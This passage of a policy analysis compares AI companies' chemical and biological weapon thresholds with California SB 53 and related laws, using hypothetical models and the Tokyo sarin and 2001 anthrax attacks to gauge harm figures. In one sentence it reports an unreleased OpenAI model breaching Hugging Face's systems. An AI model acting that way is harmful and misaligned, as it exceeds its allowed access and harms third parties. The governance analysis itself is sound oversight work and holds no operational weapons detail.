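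A model can reach Critical in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's list. Or, once someone connects it to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. The automated route covers threats that are already regulated as well as new ones. Anthropic's thresholds have no separate route for automation.

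Neither company's thresholds specifically cover a model that gives experts a great deal of help with known weapons but is not much use to novices. Such a model would reach neither High nor CB-1, and it would reach the upper thresholds only if it could also help with something new or, in OpenAI's case, do the work by itself. OpenAI's medium level used to describe this situation. The companies could reply that experts can already make known weapons and gain little from a model, but that is less convincing for an expert in a neighboring field or a small team that lacks one essential skill. The statutory weapons clause could apply to such a model because the clause does not depend on who receives the help.

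### What OpenAI's levels trigger

When a model reaches High in biology and chemistry, OpenAI must have security controls of a matching standard while developing it and safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. For the safeguards, OpenAI can rely on refusals that resist jailbreaks, monitoring that catches malicious users in time, or limiting access to people it trusts. When it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a browser and run code, OpenAI applied these safeguards without definitive evidence that the model had reached High.

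OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and judges whether the model's safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI also reserved the right to weaken its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's current position, which lets the company fall short of its own recommendations for the industry without any finding about a competitor.

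The written consequence of reaching Critical is much more severe. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 did not specify them. OpenAI also promised to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness. Anthropic does not require a comparable halt at CB-2.

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Critical level for the first time, for cybersecurity rather than biology. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI tightened its security controls, extended its monitoring, and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

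By August 18, some of Astra's training and testing met the stricter controls, but many other tasks were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned run. In September, OpenAI described how it was preparing to release Astra.

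So OpenAI treated the halt as a condition on each piece of work rather than a complete stop. The wording permits this because the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards. The company would presumably handle a Critical result in biology in much the same way. The controls would have to be different, because isolating a model from the internet does a lot to contain a cyberattack but does nothing about a user who has already learned how to make a weapon.

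OpenAI also announced on August 18 that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way and that most of the framework dated back to 2023. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's reasons concerned cyber capabilities, monitoring and model behavior during training. None suggested a problem with the biological thresholds, though a general rewrite could easily change those too. The September announcement about Astra still used version 2's definition of Critical for cybersecurity.

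### Five other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also published policies with CBRN or chemical and biological criteria in 2025. These policies set thresholds in different ways. Companies revise them often, so later editions may differ.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, from February 2025, is the closest to the statutes in wording. A model meets its threshold if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that provides material uplift beyond public research and tools and would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. California's weapons clause also refers to expert-level assistance, but it doesn't specify who receives the help or require that they could reliably succeed, and it deals with public information through an exclusion. The shared phrase suggests that the legislature may have borrowed from Amazon, but doesn't prove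 it.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a CBRN threshold for models that give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale in the company's reference scenarios. Expected harm combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, so this threshold is closer to the statutory idea of risk than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It also requires difficult estimates of likelihood and severity that a pure capability threshold avoids.

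Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes, which include the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill and the development of novel biological weapons by highly skilled people. Meta then assesses how much a model contributes to a scenario that leads to one of these outcomes. If the model gives significant uplift but would not enable the scenario, Meta does not release it. If the model would uniquely enable the scenario, Meta stops development. A second model with the same ability could arguably take both out of this highest category, because neither would uniquely enable the scenario.

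Under its Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, Microsoft assesses whether a model gives significant uplift to an actor who wants to develop and deploy a CBRN weapon. Microsoft rates the risk on four levels, much as OpenAI's beta did, and must reduce a high or critical risk to medium or low before deploying the model.

xAI relied on scores to a greater extent than the others. Its August 2025 Risk Management Framework pointed to public benchmarks of biological knowledge and set a numerical condition for deployment: the system must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. Outsiders can check a number like this more easily than a judgment about scenarios. However, the answer rate measures how well the safeguards work and not what the model is able to do. A very dangerous model could pass by refusing consistently, and a harmless one could fail by giving useless answers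 to forbidden questions. A rate just under one in twenty is also less reassuring if a user can rephrase the same question many times.

Like Anthropic and OpenAI, the other four companies defined their thresholds by threat scenarios or kinds of help rather than benchmark scores, though they may still use benchmarks as evidence.

| Developer and threshold | Actor | Task | Novelty | Consequence of crossing |
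|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 (version 3.4) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Non-novel | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (version 3.4) | Well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Design an agent and carry the work through to deployment | Novel | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more uses; advice to policymakers |
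| OpenAI, High (version 2) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a threat | Known | Security controls during development; misuse safeguards before external release |
| OpenAI, Critical (version 2) | An expert, or no human at all | Develop a threat, or complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle | Novel for experts; regulated or novel for automation | Halt development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
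| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause severe harm in a reference scenario | Not specified | Case for safety before general release |
| Meta (February 2025) | Low-skilled to highly skilled, depending on the outcome | Carry out a threat scenario | Known and novel | No release if uplift is significant; stop development if the model uniquely enables the scenario |
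| Microsoft (February 2025) | Anyone seeking a CBRN weapon | Develop and deploy a weapon | Not specified | Reduce the risk to medium or low before deployment |
| Amazon (February 2025) | A non-expert | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Not specified | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |
| xAI (August 2025) | Any user | Get answers to restricted queries | Not specified | No deployment unless the answer rate is below one in twenty |

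## Whom the model helps, how much, and compared with what

Anthropic and OpenAI define dangerous help partly by who receives it, while the weapons clause in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) describes only the help. The clause covers "expert-level assistance" from a model in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, whether the person assisted is a first-year student or a chemistry professor. The companies also measure how much difference the help makes, so their thresholds need a baseline for comparison. SB 53's exclusion for public information also sets a baseline.

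### Novices, experts and people in between

The lower company thresholds concern people with basic technical training because there are so many of them. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic reasoned that a model that helps them could greatly increase the number of actors capable of this kind of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defenses to improve as much. Helping the few people who already know how to make weapons adds no new attackers, though it may make the existing ones more dangerous.

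By May 2025 the largest developers had broadly similar thresholds for biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the frameworks of six member companies and found slight variations on the same threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The members fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people, although several also had thresholds for highly trained people.

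When companies do set thresholds for experts, these usually involve more severe weapons than the thresholds for non-experts. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, covers both groups in one definition. A model counts as hazardous if it enables people without the relevant expertise to develop, acquire or deploy any chemical or biological weapon, or if it helps experts develop the most severe ones. This is presumably because experts can already make less severe ones.

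This leaves out skilled people who want a known weapon. Microsoft's framework is unusual in naming them. In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, a model that gives a PhD-level expert "some assistance" with a known threat is rated medium, and Microsoft can still deploy it. According to *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI identified two ways to misuse ChatGPT agent for biological threats: beginners could learn to make dangerous materials, and experts could make them more easily. But OpenAI's High threshold refers only to novices.

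SB 53's weapons clause is broader here than Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. It could cover a model that supplies the one skill an experienced chemist lacks for making a known weapon, because advice that such a chemist needs is very probably expert-level.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to comply with SB 53, doesn't clearly close this gap. The framework sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Tier 1, the lowest, includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". If "minor" applies only to the uplift, a model could greatly lower the barriers for experts and remain in Tier 1. If "minor" also applies to lowering barriers, a model that gives experts major help with known weapons fits no tier.

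### Expert-level help and novice success

SB 53 may also be narrower than the company thresholds, because help can be enough for a novice without being expert-level. A model might know no more than a competent graduate student but be available at any hour and explain the same point as often as needed. Some novices who would otherwise have given up might then finish. The lower company thresholds are meant to cover this case, but under SB 53 the developer could argue that no answer met an expert's standard.

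Whether this gap is real depends on whether a court would judge the model's answers separately or together. Each answer is ordinary by itself, but together they brought a beginner through work that normally requires an expert, which could fairly be called expert-level assistance. The California Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis gives some support to judging them together. It illustrated the danger with a model that guides someone with little training through work that once took an expert. The analysis does not bind a court and predates the final text, but it suggests that lawmakers had novices in mind even though the clause does not mention them.

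In its compliance framework, OpenAI also seems to treat expert-like help as a sign that novices could succeed. Its example for Tier 2, the novice tier, is information that enables successful troubleshooting, is "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts", and would be hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals. This is only an example, so a model could presumably reach Tier 2 without providing such information.

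A single Amazon threshold requires both expert-level instruction and reliable success by a non-expert. If expert-level instruction always led to success by non-experts, the second condition would be redundant. Amazon's wording shows that at least one developer thought the two conditions were worth stating separately, though it cannot settle what California's legislature meant.

SB 53 also does not specify which expert sets the standard. It could be someone who has just finished a relevant PhD, or one of the few hundred world-leading specialists Anthropic has in mind for CB-2. If the standard is a recent PhD, the quality of help the weapons clause requires would be fairly close to that of High and CB-1. If it is a world-leading specialist, a model could enable thousands of novices to make known weapons without providing expert-level assistance.

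The lower standard is the better reading. In ordinary use, an expert is someone with specialized knowledge of a field, not necessarily one of its most accomplished members. The statute also sets the minimum harm at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, which known weapons can cause without help from a world-leading scientist. It would be strange for the legislature to set the minimum that low and then exclude most of the help that could lead to such harm.

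### How much help is enough

The four standards measure help in different ways. SB 53's "expert-level" describes the level of the help itself. CB-1's "significantly help" concerns how much better off the recipient is. OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" does too, but the assistance must also enable novices to create the threat. CB-2's "functionally substitute" compares the model with a person the team would otherwise have to recruit.

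If a model gives a perfect answer to a specialist who already knew it, the help is expert-level but provides no uplift. SB 53 would probably exclude this case too, because it separately requires that the developer's work materially contribute to the harm. The statute measures the difference the help makes by its effect on the harm, while the companies measure it by what the recipient can do that they couldn't do before.

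"Significant" and "meaningful" are open to wide interpretation. Suppose that 2 in 100 novices could complete a task without a model and 6 in 100 could do so with it. The model triples the success rate, but 94 of the 100 still fail. Anthropic could reasonably call that significant help. OpenAI could say that the model enables four more novices, or that it does not enable novices in general. The result would not meet Amazon's threshold, which requires reliable success.

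Suppose instead that the rate rises from 60 in 100 to 64. The model again helps four more people succeed, but the relative increase is only about 7 percent. Neither company's wording specifies which comparison to use. The absolute increase seems more relevant to public safety, since it determines how many more people could attempt an attack with a working weapon.

All the thresholds the Frontier Model Forum compared described the required uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which left developers to decide how much was acceptable. The Forum warned that this subjectivity could make safety benchmarks hard to compare between companies, and suggested that the industry agree on a definition.

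Time savings are particularly hard to classify. The Forum's description of dangerous help includes reducing the time, expertise and resources that low-skilled people need. If a novice could have made a weapon in a year and a model cuts this to three months, the help is significant in any ordinary sense. It is less clear that the model enabled the novice to make the weapon, as OpenAI's High threshold requires. Under SB 53, faster work would matter only if the help was expert-level and the saving contributed materially to the risk of a large harm. The saving could contribute materially if, for example, the novice would probably have given up or been caught within the year.

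Meta has moved closer to SB 53's "materially contribute" standard. Its February 2025 framework reserved the most serious category for models that would uniquely enable a threat scenario. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases its thresholds on how far a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a scenario, so a second model with the same ability can still meet the threshold. SB 53's wording has the same advantage, because a contribution can be material without being the only one available.

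"Functionally substitute" is the most demanding of the four standards and probably the easiest to apply. An evaluator can describe a team that lacks a particular specialist and ask whether, with the model's help, the team would still need to recruit one. Evaluators have no equally concrete way to tell whether help is significant.

### What the help is compared with

Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a model and some baseline, while absolute risk is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes the marginal approach as generally sensible and notes that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. But the result depends on the baseline, and developers have chosen different ones.

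*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which type they use. The baseline's date also matters, because it can stay fixed or be updated as the resources available to people change.

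| Text | Date of comparison | Does it include AI models? | Effect of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, public-information exclusion | Present | No foundation models | More information becomes exempt as people publish it |
| OpenAI, High | 2021 | Only those available in 2021 | Stays fixed |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Not stated | Not stated | Depends on Anthropic's choice |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | 2023, as an example | The best models of that year | Stays fixed if Anthropic keeps the example |
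| Amazon | Present | Not stated | Rises as public research and tools improve |
| FRONTIER Act, weapons route | Present | Apparently yes | Rises with each widely available model |

OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. When deciding which dangers to track, it also considers whether a danger is "net new". A danger qualifies only if the same kind of attacker could not cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools (for example, those available in 2021) and without frontier AI. A known type of attack can therefore be net new if AI makes it possible for a different group of people, or at a much lower cost.

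Anthropic's point of comparison has become less clear. Its 2025 threshold for novices, CBRN-3, compared what attackers could do with full access to a model against what they could do with 2023-level online resources, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic removed the appendix of detailed definitions in February 2026 and did not carry this comparison over to CB-1. The only date left is in a footnote to CB-2, where Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

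Choosing 2021 or 2023 as the baseline makes little practical difference for CB-2, because no model from either year could replace a world-leading weapons specialist. The choice would matter more for CB-1, because a 2023 chatbot could already save a novice some searching and reading. A new model's measured uplift would therefore be slightly larger against a 2021 baseline.

The Forum points out that, as general resources improve, a new model can seem to add less even while its absolute capabilities become more dangerous. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. But once ordinary models can help novices far more than the tools of 2021 did, nearly every new model will cross a threshold based on those tools, and crossing it won't show what the newest model adds. The Forum thinks fixed years may be too inflexible for the long term and treats the right baseline as an open question.

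A moving baseline has the opposite weakness. Amazon compares a model with "other publicly available research or tools" and gives internet search as an example. It does not say whether rival chatbots count as tools, and search engines now return AI-written answers. If AI models do count, each new model has to beat the last one by a wide margin to provide material uplift.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could create a "boiling frog" problem, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the best model before it, and a developer acts only on an increase of five. No release will cross the threshold, but after ten releases the chance of success will have risen by twenty points.

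According to GovAI, some companies also compare their models' risk with that of competitors' models. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk rivals have already created. If the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the analysis. These procedures make the reasoning more visible but do not limit how far the baseline can rise.

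SB 53 avoids much of this problem. Its exclusion changes with what is publicly known, so a new journal article could exempt information that counts today. Information available only from another foundation model still counts. Advice about a user's own situation is also unlikely to become exempt.

The word "expert" could still make the baseline shift over time. Experts increasingly work with AI, and by 2030 the help an expert could give may include whatever their AI tools can do. If courts used that standard, a model might have to outperform an expert using a similar model. Comparing the model with an expert working without AI would keep the standard much steadier and fit better with an exclusion that already disregards other foundation models.

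### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The federal bill described earlier would replace the quality standard with "assistance that is not publicly available". The patient model with no more than a graduate student's knowledge could then be covered even if none of its help reached expert level. This would remove the main way SB 53 may be narrower than the company thresholds, but coverage would then depend on what every other developer had released.

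Read literally, the phrase could exempt a developer because of its own product, since a model's help is publicly available once the company releases the model to everyone. The U.S. House of Representatives bill avoids this problem in its exclusion for information that is "otherwise" publicly accessible, but the weapons route lacks that word. A court would probably read the word into the route, because without it the route would cover almost nothing that an unguarded public model does.

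One company could also narrow the definition for everyone by releasing a model without safeguards. If every major model refuses to help with weapons, that help is not publicly available, and the weapons route can cover a developer whose safeguards fail. If a company then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the help becomes publicly available, and the route may no longer cover the other developers.

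### Four hypothetical models

Four hypothetical models show how these differences affect classification. The SB 53 classifications assume that each developer releases its model without effective safeguards and that the weapon could kill hundreds of people, so they depend only on the kind of help the model gives.

The first model summarizes public texts and gives no advice about a user's own situation. The second troubleshoots for novices as they make and deploy a known weapon, although a good graduate student could give any single one of its answers. The third helps a team of specialists develop a new weapon comparable in severity to COVID-19. The team already has every skill it needs, but the model shortens the project from four years to two. The fourth plans laboratory work. Once a novice connects it to automated equipment, it can produce a known biological threat from start to finish without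 further human help, but it does not help deploy the threat.

| Model | SB 53 weapons clause | CB-1 (ASL-3 protections) | CB-2 | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer of public texts | Probably not | Probably not | No | Probably not | No |
| Troubleshooter for novices | Depends on "expert-level" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Collaborator for specialists | Probably | No | No | No | Probably not |
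| Autonomous laboratory planner | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 excludes the summarizer's output as long as the summaries are similar enough to their sources. OpenAI's High threshold uses a baseline of a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, who could have found most of the same material. If the texts appeared after 2021, however, the model might provide uplift by OpenAI's measure even though SB 53 still excluded the information. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold has no exclusion for public information, so Anthropic would have to decide whether saving someone the reading amounted to significant help.

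Both companies' thresholds give the same result for the troubleshooter, the case that the lower thresholds were written for. The result under SB 53 is uncertain, because a court would have to grade the help as a whole to bring it within the statute. If the model helped only with making the weapon, the companies' results might differ too. The model would still reach High, but it might not reach CB-1, because that threshold also refers to deployment.

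The collaborator produces the opposite result. SB 53 probably covers it, because its help is of expert quality and saving two years is probably a material contribution. Novices cannot use it, which rules out CB-1 and High. It does not reach CB-2 because the team is not missing a specialist it could replace. Critical requires the model to enable an expert to develop the threat, and these experts could already do so. OpenAI might argue that halving the time makes the outcome net new, since its test takes cost into account, but that would stretch the meaning of "enable".

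If the team in the example instead lacked a world-leading specialist, and the model filled that gap through to deployment, the model would meet one of the highest thresholds, CB-2, and very likely another, Critical. It would also provide expert-level assistance under even the strictest reading of SB 53.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds differ most on the planner. It meets OpenAI's automated route to Critical, which has no equivalent in Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's CB-2 does not apply because the threat is known, and CB-1 may not apply because the planner does not help with deployment. But Anthropic could reasonably treat production as the harder part and conclude that the planner significantly helps with the whole task. The planner would have met the threshold in Anthropic's 2025 appendix, where help with producing a weapon was enough.

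SB 53 covers the planner because the planner carries out someone's request, which is a form of assistance. If the planner started the project by itself, it would be assisting nobody, and the state would have to rely on the provisions covering unsupervised crimes or evasion of human control.

The baselines begin to matter if the troubleshooter comes out several years later, when equally good troubleshooters are free to everyone. It would still reach High, because OpenAI would compare it with the tools of 2021. Its position under SB 53 would not change either, because other foundation models do not count towards the baseline. Under CB-1 the result would depend on a baseline that Anthropic no longer states. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the troubleshooter only while its help was unique, even though it would be just as useful to a novice after the others became available.

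## How much harm, and from which weapons

An attack that killed a few hundred people would easily meet the casualty figure in *California SB 53* (2025), more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would fall well short of what OpenAI calls severe harm, and much further short of the pandemic-scale events in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The three state laws list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while OpenAI and Anthropic now set thresholds only for biology and chemistry.

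### Figures for severity

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If that means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion, OpenAI's casualty threshold is about 40 times SB 53's, and its damage threshold is about 200 times SB 53's. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety measures also address many lesser harms.

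OpenAI's definition is broader than SB 53's in two ways. It counts economic damage, including lost wages and closed businesses, while SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property. It also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model helped with a hundred separate attacks that each killed or gravely injured 40 people, no single attack would meet SB 53's casualty figure, but the total of 4,000 would arguably be severe harm under OpenAI's definition. The High threshold fits this reading, because OpenAI associates it partly with the danger of more frequent attacks.

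Anthropic gives no number for either of its thresholds. CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, refers to events at least comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions of people. OpenAI's Critical level is similar in scale, with OpenAI warning that a new biological agent could cause millions of deaths.

CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons, is harder to place because it refers only to "catastrophic damages". Anthropic writes in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that "catastrophic risk" generally means the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. The company uses the term in its plain sense and addresses SB 53's definition in a separate compliance framework.

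If CB-1 used "catastrophic" in the same sense, it would cover very little, because few known weapons within a novice's reach could destabilize global systems. The lower threshold might then require more harm than the upper one. CB-1 more plausibly refers to harm less severe than that of COVID-19, but the policy does not specify whether that means fifty casualties or fifty thousand.

### The Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters

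Two real attacks help put these figures in context. Neither involved an AI model, so only the size of the harm can be compared.

On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) reports 12 deaths, 54 people severely injured, 980 moderately affected and more than 5,000 who sought medical help. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020) cites police figures of 13 deaths and 6,226 injury reports.

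The deaths alone would not meet SB 53's figure. Adding the 54 severe injuries in Byers' count brings the total to 66, which would meet it. The margin is small, because the attack would fall short if a court decided that 16 of those injuries were not serious. The releases took place on several trains, but one group carried them out together on one morning, so they were very probably a single incident. Meeting either the casualty figure or the property damage figure is enough, so the damage does not need to be estimated.

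The Tokyo attack, which Sugiyama and colleagues call the largest terrorist attack on civilians with a military nerve agent in modern times, would probably not have met the casualty figures in earlier versions of the state laws. A California Assembly analysis of a draft of SB 53 gives the figure as more than 100 people, and the RAISE Act as first passed required 100 or more. The attack would have met those figures only if a few dozen of the moderately affected victims also counted as seriously injured.

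The survivors might well count as seriously injured if "serious injury" includes lasting harm. Most victims had mild symptoms that reportedly disappeared within a month. But Sugiyama and colleagues analyzed annual questionnaires from 747 survivors and found that many still reported problems years later. Five years after the attack, 79 percent of respondents said their eyes tired easily, and after fourteen years 78 percent did. About 35 percent showed signs of post-traumatic stress over the whole period. The respondents were only 12 percent of the survivors, and people with lasting problems were probably more likely to take part, so these rates can't be applied to everyone exposed. But they do show that the number of serious injuries could remain uncertain for years.

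The Tokyo sarin attack would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Even with all 980 moderately affected people included, the casualty total is 1,046. It reaches the thousands only if it also includes people with mild symptoms, whose injuries were not grave. The attack was also far smaller in scale than COVID-19.

The anthrax letters mailed to American media organizations and congressional offices in 2001 did much less harm to people. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* records 22 cases that autumn, eleven inhalational and eleven cutaneous (affecting the skin). Five people died. A laboratory worker processing samples for the investigation became another case in March 2002. Even if every case counts as serious, the total is less than half of what SB 53 requires. A developer could also argue that letters to different recipients in different states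 were separate incidents, although it seems more natural to describe them as one campaign.

The attack comes closer to the property figure but probably does not meet it either. Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012) reports that researchers at Concordia University put the cost of making sure buildings were free of the bacteria at $320 million. Investigators had to test 26 structures and decontaminate seven. The cost of decontaminating a building is a reasonable measure of the damage to it, but the cost of testing one that turns out to be clean probably isn't. Estimates that include the medical response come close to $1 billion, but medical care is not property damage.

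| | Tokyo subway, 1995 | Anthrax letters, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 12 or 13 | 5 |
| Other casualties | 54 severely injured, 980 moderately affected, thousands with mild symptoms | 17 ill |
| Cleanup cost | Not needed for the comparison | $320 million |
| SB 53 figure (more than 50 people or $1 billion) | Met, if severe injuries count | Not met |
| RAISE Act as first passed (100 people or $1 billion) | Met only if some moderate injuries count | Not met |
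| OpenAI's severe harm (thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars) | Not met | Not met |
| Anthropic's CB-2 comparison (COVID-19) | Not met | Not met |

### Why the thresholds can still cover smaller attacks

OpenAI's threshold can cover attacks like these. OpenAI uses the severity figure mainly to decide which kinds of capability to track. One of its five criteria for a tracked category is that some plausible threat in the area could cause severe harm, and biology and chemistry meet it as a category. The High threshold then depends on whether a model enables novices to create known threats, and does not require an estimate of how many people a particular weapon would kill. A model that could guide a novice through making a weapon like the one used in Tokyo would therefore reach High, even though that attack killed only 12 or 13 people.

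A casualty count would be a poor test of a model because the same ability can lead to very different results. Byers writes that Aum Shinrikyo had already shown it could make a more effective weapon than the one it used in Tokyo. The death toll depended partly on the attackers' choices and mistakes, which a developer could not have predicted from the help they received. *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* attributes the limited spread in the anthrax case to the disease not passing from person to person, and credits antibiotics and decontamination with preventing further cases.

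SB 53 handles this uncertainty differently, by defining catastrophic risk in terms of harm that might happen. An attack that makes 22 people ill does not meet the figure, but the help the attackers received could still have posed a catastrophic risk if a much larger attack was foreseeable. Published estimates would make it easy to argue that a larger anthrax attack was foreseeable. *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* (Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid, 1997) models the release of three biological agents over a suburb of a major city. It estimates an economic impact of $477.7 million to $26.2 billion for every 100,000 people exposed, depending on the agent, with anthrax the highest.

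The statutory and company figures are far apart. A loss at the bottom of the range would be less than SB 53's $1 billion property figure even if all of it counted as property damage, though the number of people who fell ill might still meet the law's casualty figure. A loss at the top would be many times the property figure but far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition. However, an attack that costly would very likely kill or gravely injure thousands of people, which OpenAI's definition counts as severe harm regardless of the cost.

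A model that can help novices only with a crude chemical weapon able to injure about a dozen people would not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the foreseeable harm is too small. CB-1 would probably not apply either. But OpenAI's High threshold, as worded, could apply, because the weapon is a known chemical threat. OpenAI could therefore have the threshold that covers the smallest attack, even though its numerical definition of harm is the highest. OpenAI might object that High concerns a set of reference threats, which need not include every crude weapon.

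The severity figure still has practical effects, because OpenAI sets no threshold for a kind of risk that fails its criteria. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 partly for this reason, and now handles it through other policies. The figure may also influence which tests the company pays for. Evaluators who are mostly worried about attacks that could kill thousands may spend little time testing a model's ability to help with smaller attacks, even where the threshold covers them.

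### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Both companies' early policies covered the same four kinds of weapon as the state laws. In April 2025, about five months before California enacted SB 53, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into a research category, which has no High or Critical level. The category covers areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking.

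OpenAI's reasons mostly concern nuclear weapons. Although basic information about their design is public, the expertise needed to build one that works is extensive and classified. There are also physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material and specialized equipment. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

This is a reasonable argument against a public nuclear threshold. OpenAI also requires, among other things, that a risk be measurable and plausible, with an identifiable path to severe harm. A company without access to classified information may not know which of a model's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and its graders could mistake a confident error for a dangerous insight. A government laboratory is much better placed to run the tests. Because of the physical barriers, a user could also get correct answers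 to every question and still have no weapon.

OpenAI's safety work still covers nuclear weapons, even though they are in the research category. OpenAI builds safeguards to keep its models from helping with high-risk requests about weapons, and tests how well the models refuse. It promises to consult American national security officials, and lists stronger safeguards as a possible response if a model develops the relevant ability. That ability includes significantly speeding up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, without detection. "Access" could include help with obtaining a finished weapon, which SB 53 does not clearly cover.

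But "heighten safeguards" in consultation with the government is much vaguer than the response attached to High. Without a threshold, outsiders also can't tell as easily when OpenAI should have acted. And the physical barriers matter less for a state that already has material and facilities and lacks only some of the expertise.

The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI does not claim they require classified expertise or fissile material. It writes that its nuclear work informs its work on the "related but distinct" radiological risks, and that it will prioritize nuclear weapons because they could do far more damage. That is a good reason to study nuclear weapons first, but it doesn't show that radiological weapons are too difficult to evaluate. Radiological weapons could be especially relevant to a statute that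 counts property damage, because contamination can make buildings unusable even when few people are hurt.

OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses the statutory harm figure and has the same difference in coverage. Its description of CBRN risk names all four kinds of weapon, but OpenAI says it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and repeats its reasons for treating nuclear weapons separately. OpenAI promises to continue developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks.

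Anthropic went further in February 2026 by removing the two categories from its weapons thresholds without creating a research category for them. The current Responsible Scaling Policy does not explain why. Another threshold might cover part of the gap. It applies to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate research in domains that affect international security, and Anthropic lists weapons development as an example. But for now Anthropic evaluates only the automation of AI research, and a model could give a weapons program important help long before it could automate the work of a large research team.

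Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon kept thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a whole in their 2025 policies, rather than narrowing the list. A developer can define a threshold for all four and rely on government partners for the nuclear tests. The disadvantage is that readers may assume the testing is more complete than it is.

### Chemical weapons and Anthropic's proposal

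Both companies still have thresholds for chemical weapons, but these weapons would rarely reach the upper ones. OpenAI's example for Critical is a novel threat comparable to a new biological agent with high mortality and easy transmission. A chemical cannot spread from person to person as a disease can, so a chemical weapon would rarely be comparable. The same applies to CB-2, where the potential harm is compared with that of a pandemic. In practice, chemical weapons matter mainly for High and CB-1.

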